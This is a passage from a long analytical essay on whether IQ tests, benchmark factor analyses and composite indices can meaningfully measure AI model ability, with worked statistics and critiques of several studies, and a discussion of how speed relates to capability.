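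The two leading models tied at 145, the highest score the Mensa Norway test can give, so one might still be far more capable than the other. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a score above that limit, so the extra five points presumably come from a different conversion. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) extended the trend in TrackingAI's results along a straight line to 170 in September 2026, a score no model could get on this test, however capable it was.

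### Public and private puzzles

Mensa Norway's puzzles are on the internet, so a model may have met them, or people's discussions of the answers, during training. Lott therefore made a second set of puzzles and kept it offline. CryptoSlate's figures from April 2025 allow a comparison:

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
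| o1 Pro, puzzles in words | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro, puzzles as images | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |

Memorising seven or eight answers would be enough to explain why o3 scored 20 points higher on the public Mensa test than on the offline one. But the offline puzzles may be harder, or Lott may convert scores on them to IQ points more strictly. CryptoSlate notes that TrackingAI averages each model's seven latest attempts but publishes no margin of error, and that its conversion to the IQ scale is unclear. The version of o1 Pro that saw images did better on the offline test than on the Mensa test, which memorised answers can't explain. That result could be chance, or the pictures in the Mensa test may be harder to read.

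The offline scores still support a real improvement. They rose from about 70 for the best model in May 2024 to about 125 in September 2025, according to Jaš, and o1 kept its lead over other models when Lott first tried the new puzzles on it. But the scores cannot show that the models solved an unfamiliar kind of problem, because a company can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing Lott's. Lott also sends his puzzles to the company's computers every time he tests a model there.

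### What the time limit would do to a machine

Mensa Norway's limit leaves a person 43 seconds per puzzle on average, and finishing early earns no bonus. Suppose a program can solve every puzzle in the test but leaves blank any that it does not reach in time. Its score then depends on the processor as follows, at 2.7 points per puzzle:

| Time per puzzle | Puzzles solved in 25 minutes | IQ |
|---|---|---|
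| 2 minutes | 12 | Too low to score |
| 1 minute | 25 | About 118 |
| 40 seconds | 35 | 145 |
| 0.01 seconds | 35 | 145 |

A processor three times as fast takes this program from no score to the maximum without changing how it solves the puzzles. But a second program that never finds the pattern in the ten hardest puzzles would stay at about 118 on any processor.

CryptoSlate lists unlimited processing speed as one way a machine's test conditions differ from a person's. If nobody enforces the 25-minute limit, the first program scores 145 even when it takes an hour per puzzle. For people, working within the limit is part of what the test measures, and the norms reflect it. A machine's time per puzzle depends on the hardware its owner has paid for, so its score under an enforced limit would partly reflect the owner's budget.

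### IQ scores without an IQ test

Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, started AI IQ, a website that gives IQ scores to more than 50 models without setting them an IQ test. As VentureBeat describes it, Shea sorts twelve existing AI benchmarks into four kinds of reasoning: abstract, mathematical, programming and academic. He converts each benchmark result into IQ points with a curve he drew by hand, then averages the scores for the four kinds. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, about 136.

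Shea tries to be cautious by limiting how far an easy or widely leaked benchmark can raise a score and by deducting points for missing results. But an IQ is a rank among people, and no representative sample of people has taken these benchmarks, which include research-level mathematics. Someone therefore has to decide which benchmark result corresponds to an IQ of 130, and another person could convert the results differently.

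Shea's formula averages the four scores, which is also not how test-makers combine them. A person who scores 130 on each of four tests is rarer than a person who scores 130 on one, so their combined IQ is higher than 130. If the tests correlate at 0.5 with one another, the average of the four has a standard deviation only 0.79 times that of a single test. Scoring two standard deviations above the mean on all four is then equivalent to scoring about 2.5 above it overall, which gives a combined IQ of 138, compared with 130 under Shea's formula. Shea describes IQ as a metaphor in his documentation, according to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*.

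The two websites also show different rates of AI improvement. On Shea's scale, the best models gained about 60 points in the 30 months to early 2026, or 1.6 standard deviations a year. On the Mensa puzzles, the leading score rose by 60 points in 16 months, or three standard deviations a year. Altman's impression was one standard deviation a year. The rate depends on the test, so it can't be used to forecast when a machine will reach some higher IQ.

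Another approach counts how many people can match the machine. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026) applies it to the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. About 4.1 million people are born in the United States each year and six make the American team, so a team member is one in 680,000, which corresponds to a "Math IQ" of 170 on the bell curve. An American gets a perfect score about once every two years, which corresponds to 177. The post reports that AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026 and concludes that their Math IQ is at least 177.

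How many people achieve something depends on more than ability. Most of the 4.1 million never train for the olympiad, and the rules limit the American team to six members. A country with a tenth as many births also sends six, so the same achievement would give its pupils a Math IQ of 163.

A pocket calculator shows the weakness most clearly. It multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any of the eight billion people alive, which on the bell curve gives it an "arithmetic IQ" of at least 195. That score would be due to speed, but it would not measure whether the calculator can do anything else.

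### What a score predicts in people but not in models

Psychologists use grids of shapes because people who do well on them also tend to do well at reading, arithmetic, and learning a job. Someone who scores 145 on the Mensa test can almost certainly read a clock and remember that morning's conversation, but neither ability can safely be inferred from an AI model's score.

*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which a range of models did remarkably well on verbal questions but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles. One critic quoted by VentureBeat says that GPT-5.5 has nearly saturated a hard academic benchmark yet fails a clock-reading test half the time. Another pointed out that the best model had scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 two months earlier. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on that test,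 so a particular gap may not last, but an IQ score of 136 does not reveal the gap while it exists.

A standard formula for test questions makes the problem more precise:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, with 0 as the average, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates more able from less able people. If *a* is 1.5, an average person has a 95 percent chance on an easy question (*b* = −2) and a 5 percent chance on a hard one (*b* = 2), so their expected score is one out of two. A model that usually solves the hard question and fails the easy one also scores about one out of two. That total is average, but no value of θ fits the model's pattern of answers, because in this formula anyone likely to solve the hard question is even more likely to solve the easy one.

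Putting the puzzles into words also makes the scores harder to interpret. A person looking at a grid has to notice that the shading matters and the size does not. Whoever describes the grid chooses which features to mention, and may solve part of the puzzle in doing so. o1 Pro scored 36 points higher on the Mensa puzzles in words than as images. The norms come from people who saw the images, so they don't fully apply to the higher score. The lower score partly measures how well the model processes images.

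The scores still have value. A model that solves 33 out of 35 puzzles without having seen the answers can find patterns of that kind. But we would need evidence from models to conclude that it is as able as a person with the same score.

### Reddy's case against human tests

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that human tests cannot meaningfully measure language models at all. The study set eight models questions based on CHC theory, the layered model of human abilities, and analysed 1,800 answers. A program marked an answer correct only if it matched the expected one exactly. Another language model then judged whether the answer contained the right idea. GPT-5's results show how far the two could differ:

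| Ability | Exact match | Judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 56% | 84% |
| Acquired knowledge | 100% | 48% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 28% | 97% |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 76% |

All eight models scored 100 percent for acquired knowledge under exact matching, while the judge gave them between 25 and 62 percent. Reddy calculates that the probability of eight models getting all 50 questions right by chance is 1 in 10¹²⁰, and treats this as proof that the tests are invalid.

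The calculation, (1 ÷ 2⁵⁰)⁸, gives the chance that eight people flipping coins would answer all 50 questions correctly. It doesn't apply to models that know the answers. Reddy's example of a knowledge question asks for the capital of France. If each model had a 99.9 percent chance of answering each question correctly, the chance that all 400 answers were right would be 67 percent (0.999⁴⁰⁰).

A scoring mistake seems the most likely reason the judge marked most of those answers wrong. In Reddy's example, an answer that names Paris and adds a little history scores zero on exact matching, so models that add such detail should not have reached 100 percent. The results also contradict the abstract, which reports exact-match accuracy on knowledge as close to zero.

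The study's IQ scores are no more reliable. From the same answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets an IQ of 121 by one method and 81 by another. By the first method it scores above GPT-5, which gets 100, although the judge gave GPT-5 higher marks in all four abilities. Reddy also reports a worse mismatch for models with higher IQs, but the mismatch index multiplies the gap between the two markings by the IQ, so part of this pattern comes from the formula itself.

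In the study, GPT-5 scored 97 percent in mathematics when the marker accepted an explanation around the right answer, and 28 percent when the marker did not. This gap comes from a fault in the marking, which examiners can fix by asking for short answers or marking for meaning.

Reddy's philosophical argument is stronger than the statistics. CHC theory is based on people, who have a small working memory and forget things, while a language model can attend to a whole document at once. Reddy compares testing a model this way to measuring the "athleticism" of a river by its speed. The comparison is a fair reason not to call the result intelligence in the human sense. But the river's speed is still measurable, and a mathematics test can still show whether a model solves mathematics problems.

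### A score built from ten human abilities

The subtitle of IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls for a new IQ test for AI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) assembled something close to one from the tests psychologists use on people. They define an AGI as an AI with at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and at least the same skill at each. The 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed CHC theory.

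"A Definition of AGI" takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, gives each a weight of 10 percent, and divides each into narrower skills. A system that matches a well-educated adult on every skill gets an AGI score of 100 percent.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
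| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
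| Visual processing | Find the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Other models have since overtaken GPT-5, so 57 percent describes AI in 2025, not late 2026. GPT-5's profile matters more here than its total. It earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 for everything else. Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged.

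The worst gap was in storing new memories, where both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and describe how users work around it. A programmer, for example, pastes a whole project into the conversation each time because the model has kept nothing from the day before. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that these can make a system look more general than it is.

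The total depends on the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues call one of many possible configurations. Adding the marks also fits poorly with their comparison of the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, because in a sum a good mark in mathematics makes up for having no memory. If they had multiplied the ten marks, both models would have scored zero. They recommend publishing the whole profile, noting that a system with 90 percent overall and no long-term memory would still be severely limited. Gabriel Alfour, one of Hendrycks's coauthors, has argued in a separate essay that there is no such thing as an IQ for AI. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* lists that essay as a counterpoint to its own method.

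The marking also leaves room for judgement, so different people could give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. This makes cheating harder, since a company can't train its model on questions that nobody has written yet. They advise examiners to reword known questions for the same reason.

A full score is also a high standard for a person, because it requires mastery of all ten areas. A university graduate who has forgotten calculus would lose two points.

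### Speed as one ability among ten

The Speed section of the AGI score has ten skills worth one point each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Neither earned any for scanning a page for a target, comparing two things, reacting to a signal, choosing between signals, telling briefly presented stimuli apart, judging which of two numbers is larger, or moving a mouse pointer. Psychologists use several of these kinds of tasks to study mental speed in people.

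Hendrycks and colleagues explain that GPT-4 lacked the means to do many of these tasks, and that GPT-5 was slow at handling images and sound and often took a long time when it reasoned before answering. Neither model was notably fast by this measure, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard.

The total score rose by 30 points between the two models, but the Speed score did not change. Reasoning contributed seven of those points, and mathematics and hearing contributed six each.

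Someone who thinks that AI is mainly fast could fairly object that the marks stop at the level of a capable adult. A model that reads a novel in seconds gets the same single point as one that reads at an adult's pace, so three out of ten is a poor description of a system that is extremely fast with text and slow with everything else.

Greater speed would have closed only part of the gap between GPT-5's score and full marks. Full marks in Speed would have raised its total from 57 to 64 percent. Speed also plays a part in producing ideas fluently, searching a picture and keeping up a spoken conversation. Also getting full marks for the skills that include those would have brought the total to 68 percent. The other 32 points were for things such as remembering yesterday's conversation, reasoning about images and not making up facts.

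Reddy also recorded how long models took to answer, and these timings don't depend on the disputed scoring. Models took two or three seconds to answer simple factual questions and between 15 seconds and a minute for complex reasoning. The slowest answer to a matrix puzzle took 62 seconds, while Mensa Norway's time limit gives a person an average of 43 seconds per puzzle.

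## Whether AI ability lies on a single scale

A single score for an AI model, whether an IQ or a total over the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues weight equally, is informative only if models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others. People show this pattern, which is why psychologists can summarise their results on many tests with *g*. Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, or standard set of questions, as a test.

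### Factor analysis on a small table

Suppose four models take three tests and get these invented percentages of right answers:

| Model | Maths | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 80 |

Maths correlates with coding at 0.76 and with history at 0.87, and coding correlates with history at 0.34. Because all the correlations are positive, they form a small positive manifold. A researcher rescales each test's scores to the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and here it accounts for 78 percent of the variation. Factor analysis, a related method, models only the variation that the tests share, so it usually gives a somewhat lower figure.

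Model D ranks first on this component and A ranks last, as one would expect. But the component doesn't show that C is far better than B at coding and worse at history.

The first component can account for most of the variation without measuring general ability. If the history marks were 80, 50, 60 and 30, it would still account for 78 percent of the variation, but a high score on it would mean being good at maths and coding and bad at history. Researchers therefore also check that the correlations between subjects are positive.

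If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*, and there are *k* tests, then:

first component's share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Four unrelated tests give 25 percent, which is the lowest possible share. Four tests that all correlate at 0.9 give 92.5 percent.

### A general factor in language models

For their paper *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac downloaded test results for thousands of models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near-copies, so they removed those with very similar names and the same size, which left 591. They used 12 tests, including school mathematics, common sense, law, medicine and the reading of historical texts.

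The AI models' scores on different tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the models' scores, whereas the human general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

The factor may be stronger in models than in people partly because of the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations. On the six tests with the fewest questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also left out spatial ability. But even the verbal tests in Wechsler's batteries, which resemble one another, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

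Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but that structure did not fit the data. They found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading. AI models that differ along one main dimension, as people do, need not have the same narrower abilities as people.

It is also unclear whether the general factor should count as intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai argue in *Defining Intelligence* that intelligence is the capacity to achieve new goals, and that the way companies now train and test AI tends to produce achievement or expertise instead. Chollet similarly objected to judging intelligence by skill alone. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open, so they call their factor "artificial general ability".

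A later analysis covered 156 models and ten benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation. They suspected that the benchmarks largely measured the same thing, so they gave ten models Raven's matrices and two other tests that psychologists use on people:

- The spatial working memory test requires finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that cannot contain one.
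- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test requires working out a sorting rule from feedback and noticing when it changes.

The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor extends beyond the usual exam questions. However, results on Raven's matrices shown as images correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. They correlated at 0.87 with results on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, though only six models had results on both. Such small samples make all these figures uncertain, but a general score may not measure the ability to reason about pictures.

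Haznitrama and colleagues also compared the models with small groups of people, which is more directly relevant to whether AI thinks as humans do. The models did better when a test used text, while people found Raven's matrices much easier as pictures. In the box search, people's average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers described the same picture in words.

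A human mind running at high speed should have trouble with the same versions of a test as other people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came close to this pattern. For the other eight models, the correlation with what people found difficult was near zero or negative.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor changed as the technology did. He collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the table was empty because early models had no results on the newer benchmarks and companies stopped reporting the older ones. He used four benchmarks for his comparison over time, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

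| Period | Models | First component's share | Share that random data exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Not calculated |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through many steps before answering. Krakauer thinks that the companies all first built larger versions of much the same model, which improved every ability together, and then began to specialise. In this period he sees signs of a second dimension, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a wide range of facts.

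The figure of 64 percent is very weak evidence for this. With only four models, four columns of random numbers would also give a first component that explains about 60 percent of the variance on average. Krakauer himself says he cannot confirm a second dimension with so few models.

The earlier fall from 92 to 80 percent is more reliable, but it may have a simpler cause. As models improve, they approach full marks on the easier benchmarks, and the small differences that remain are largely due to chance. This weakens the correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer acknowledges that a benchmark is useless for this kind of analysis once the leading models are close to full marks.

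He also looked for specialisation by removing the general component from the results of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

But the calculation would produce nearly the same average correlation even if no ability came at the expense of another. The general component was almost the plain average of a model's five marks, so after subtracting it, the model's above-average results must balance its below-average ones. With five tests, this gives an average correlation of about −0.25 (−1 ÷ 4). The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53, which suggests narrower abilities below the general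 one.

### Release date, size and training data

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which is enough to make their scores correlate, just as mixing people of different ages strengthened the link between reaction time and ability. To check for this, Krakauer estimated how much each benchmark score rises with release date and subtracted that amount. On five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent and all the correlations remained positive, so release date explains only part of the factor.

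Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and general ability, so size accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in ability. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either set correlates with scores on a history test. If every test correlated equally with every other, there would be no statistical evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

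Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The factor most closely related to model size accounted for 72 percent of the variation that five factors jointly explained. When Kearns added size to the analysis and changed how the analysis treated scores near the top and bottom of the range, three factors replaced this one, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 percent.

The three factors seem to result from the change in how the analysis treated the scores, because that change produced almost the same three (41, 37 and 14 percent) without any information about size. Taking account of size alone reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which left much of the pattern unexplained. A factor that follows size could still be a general ability, caused by size, if larger networks are better at most things.

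Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a company with more or better text can improve its model's performance in law, medicine and history together. Companies seldom publish enough about their data for researchers to measure this effect. Also, many of the models on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few originals, so 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would.

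These studies all scored models on right answers or successful moves and did not record how long a model took, so slower processors would not have changed the general factor. Ilić and Gignac note that researchers had not compared language models on processing speed, although such a comparison is possible.

If the factor partly reflects size, models that score higher on it may even be slower. A model that uses 70 billion parameters for every word does about ten times as much arithmetic per word as one that uses 7 billion, so it takes longer on the same processor.

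### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the same kind of formula that psychologists use for single test questions, but applies it to whole benchmarks:

expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer adjusts all these values together until the formula matches the known results as closely as possible.

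The method can compare models that never took the same test. If models A and B took an old benchmark, and B and C took a newer one, B's results show how much harder the newer one is, so Epoch can place A and C on the same scale. This is useful because old benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

The formula works equally well if one adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, so Epoch has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores are unrelated to IQ scores and are not normed on any group of people, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model has matched a person with an IQ of 150. As with IQ, percentage comparisons don't work either, so a model at 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one at 130.

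Each additional point on the index raises the odds of a right answer. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an *a* of 0.1, a model at 130 would be expected to score 27 percent, one at 140 50 percent, and one at 150 73 percent. Every ten points multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On a benchmark with an *a* of 0.2, ten points multiplies them by about 7.4. The index therefore measures how far apart two models are, but what the gap means in practice depends on the task.

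The index also relies on the assumption that a single capability explains a model's results, so uneven performance across benchmarks counts as error. Many of the benchmarks test mathematics, programming or science, so gains in those subjects affect the index more than gains in abilities that few benchmarks cover. Like the factor studies, the index is based on results and does not measure running speed.

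### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they think nobody has a neutral way to list all the possible goals and environments and decide how much each should count.

A small invented example shows why the choice matters:

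| System | Maths | Vision | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 55 |

With equal weights, B leads 65 to 60. If maths counts for half and the other two abilities for a quarter each, A leads by about 68 to 64. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids an arbitrary list by giving simpler environments more weight, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that this is just one of many reasonable choices. They add that people usually choose tasks they are good at. Humans can't sense electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, yet we rarely count this against our general intelligence.

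They call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, in behaviour or inner workings, and "strange" to the extent that it does not. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman abilities alongside surprising errors. For example, an image-recognition program can mislabel a photograph after researchers alter it too slightly for people to notice. Later experiments found that such programs were responding consistently to image features that people cannot see. The errors came from a different way of recognising objects, and running the programs faster would not have made it more human.

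Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a ridiculous mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. Like Bostrom, they also hold that we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high IQ score.

Their case is weaker where they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are largely separate. They say little about the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, which is strong evidence that these abilities are related. Language models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly, so for similar models and tests, one number preserves a good deal of information.

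A strong general factor is still compatible with a jagged profile, because the general factor describes how models differ from each other, while jaggedness describes how a model compares with people. Suppose one model scores 60 percent in mathematics and 10 percent in reading clocks, and a better model scores 90 and 20 percent. The two abilities rise together, but both models may be better than the average person at mathematics and far worse than a child at reading clocks. A model could therefore score higher than every other model on a single scale and still lack an ability that almost every person has.

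### Superintelligence without a single scale

If intelligence is not a single quantity, the idea of a superintelligence may seem confused. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised this objection in a review of Bostrom's book. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, quotes Davis's charge that Bostrom treats intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value".

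MIRI answers that Bostrom used a single quantity only to simplify his equations, and that he said one could instead describe a mind by a profile of many abilities. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also agree with the critics that intelligence is not a single quantity. They point out that the same is true of animal intelligence, yet people are far more capable than chimpanzees.

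Their reply refutes the claim that superintelligence is meaningless without a scale. Suppose a system C scored 95 for maths, 85 for vision and 90 for persuasion. It would beat both A and B in the table above however we weighted the abilities. Bostrom's definition requires this kind of superiority in virtually all domains, so we could recognise a superintelligence without knowing its total score.

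The reply doesn't show that such a system will exist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is more likely to greatly surpass people in some areas and remain behind in others, as long as it works differently from a brain. But an AI could work differently from a brain and still leave people with no lasting advantage. Calculators work very differently from brains and are better at every kind of arithmetic they were designed for.

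MIRI cites a version of the intelligence explosion argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that uses programming ability instead of intelligence. If an AI can program better than we can, it may create an AI that programs better still, and if other reasoning abilities improve along with programming, they will grow too. This argument assumes that those abilities improve together, but not that they lie on a single scale.

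The factor studies give some support to the idea of a single scale, since models that program well also tend to do well on other tests. But in a small sample, Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between programming and a difficult test of general knowledge. Even a strong correlation would not show that making a model better at programming improves its other abilities, because greater size or better data may have improved them all. MIRI itself lists it as an open question whether other abilities would lag far behind the one that improves fastest.

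Davis separately questioned how much power greater intelligence would bring. In MIRI's paraphrase, elephants have larger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison, and squirrels are faster than turtles but have no decisive advantage over them. Davis also objected that "all that running faster does is to save you time", since a slower system could eventually do the same things.

MIRI replies that saving time is what would make a fast AI powerful. It imagines a community of AI scientists whose only advantage is thinking a million times faster than those around them, like Vinge's prisoner. MIRI says these scientists could make more than a century of intellectual progress in an hour. It concedes that the outside world could hold them back, for example if a discovery required a giant particle accelerator.

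## Speed and ability in present AI systems

MIRI's imagined scientists differ from everyone else only in speed. Engineers can change a program's speed and its method separately, and chess programmers have done both for decades.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the results of a 1,000-game match between its program AlphaZero and Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, even though it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 60 million.

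Stockfish evaluated positions using criteria that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played millions of games against itself, and trained a neural network to estimate who was winning and which moves were worth searching. It could then skip most of the moves that Stockfish searched.

AlphaZero also ran on four special AI chips, which could together perform up to about 370 trillion simple operations a second, or roughly 6 billion for each position it examined. Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores and spent about 2,000 processor cycles on each position. So AlphaZero probably did more arithmetic than Stockfish, and the match shows only that better judgement can make up for examining a thousandth as many positions.

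DeepMind also tried giving AlphaZero less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won overall with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and began to lose only when it had about a thirtieth. So on that hardware, AlphaZero's method could make up for having between ten and thirty times less thinking time. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, and the new version played better even though it examined fewer positions per second.

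Extra computing time makes game programs stronger. In 2021 Andy Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Over most of the range he studied, a program needed about twice as much computing as its opponent to win two games out of three. The gains stopped once a program played perfectly, which happened sooner on small boards.

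Jones also found that programs could trade computing during training for computing during the game. A program trained with ten times as much computing could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much during the game. A program that has learned more beforehand needs to search less, until it is hardly searching at all.

### A faster chip and a longer answer

A language model can be run on a faster chip or given more test-time compute, which is the computation a trained model uses while answering, for example on longer reasoning or repeated attempts. More test-time compute changes what the model does, whereas a faster chip only makes it do the same thing sooner.

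The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI has previewed a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 14 times its normal speed. At that top speed, a 14-hour job would take one hour. The answer would be no better, except by chance, because language models pick their words partly at random.

The user could spend the other 13 hours on 13 more attempts. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts have a 51 percent chance of producing at least one right answer. Repeated attempts are the easiest way to turn greater speed into greater ability in present systems, but they work only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.

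A few tasks require speed itself. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) argues that an AI assistant working in real time, with live video and sound, must be designed to respond with very little delay. For such an assistant, as for Dennett's animal that must recognise a predator, a good answer may come too late to be useful.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then:

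chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries, on average, will almost certainly fail on a single attempt but will probably succeed at least once in a thousand.

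A chance of exactly zero, as in the last row, is rare for a language model. The model usually picks each token at random from a list of probabilities, so it could eventually produce almost any text. But if a proof needs 1,000 particular tokens in a row, and the model gives each a probability of one half, the chance of getting the whole proof is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. That puts the proof as far out of reach as a 1,000-bit program is for Levin's search.

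Real attempts are not independent either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of an older model, GPT-5 Pro, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. It solved six problems in each run, and eight in total. If every problem had been equally likely to fall on every attempt, one would expect about 11 in total, with hardly any solved twice. In fact the model solved four problems both times. Some problems suited it and most did not, so the second run added less than the formula predicts. (Newer models have since done far better on this test.)

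### Whether training adds ability

The same formula was behind a dispute in 2025 about reinforcement learning, the training method that made reasoning models possible. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Models score much higher after this training. Researchers disagreed about whether it gave them new abilities or made existing ones easier to draw out.

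Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the untrained models caught up when given a few hundred attempts and often solved more of the problems.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 problems, the untrained model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each of 80 and no chance of solving the other 20. Training raises its chance to 90 percent on 60 of the 80 but reduces it to zero on the remaining 20 of that group.

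| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 54 |
| 10 | 15 | 60 |
| 256 | 80 | 60 |

On the 60 problems where training helped, the untrained model would need about 114 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of success. Yue's reading fits the speed view fairly well, because an untrained model that ran 114 times as fast and had a perfect way of checking its answers could have matched the trained one on those problems.

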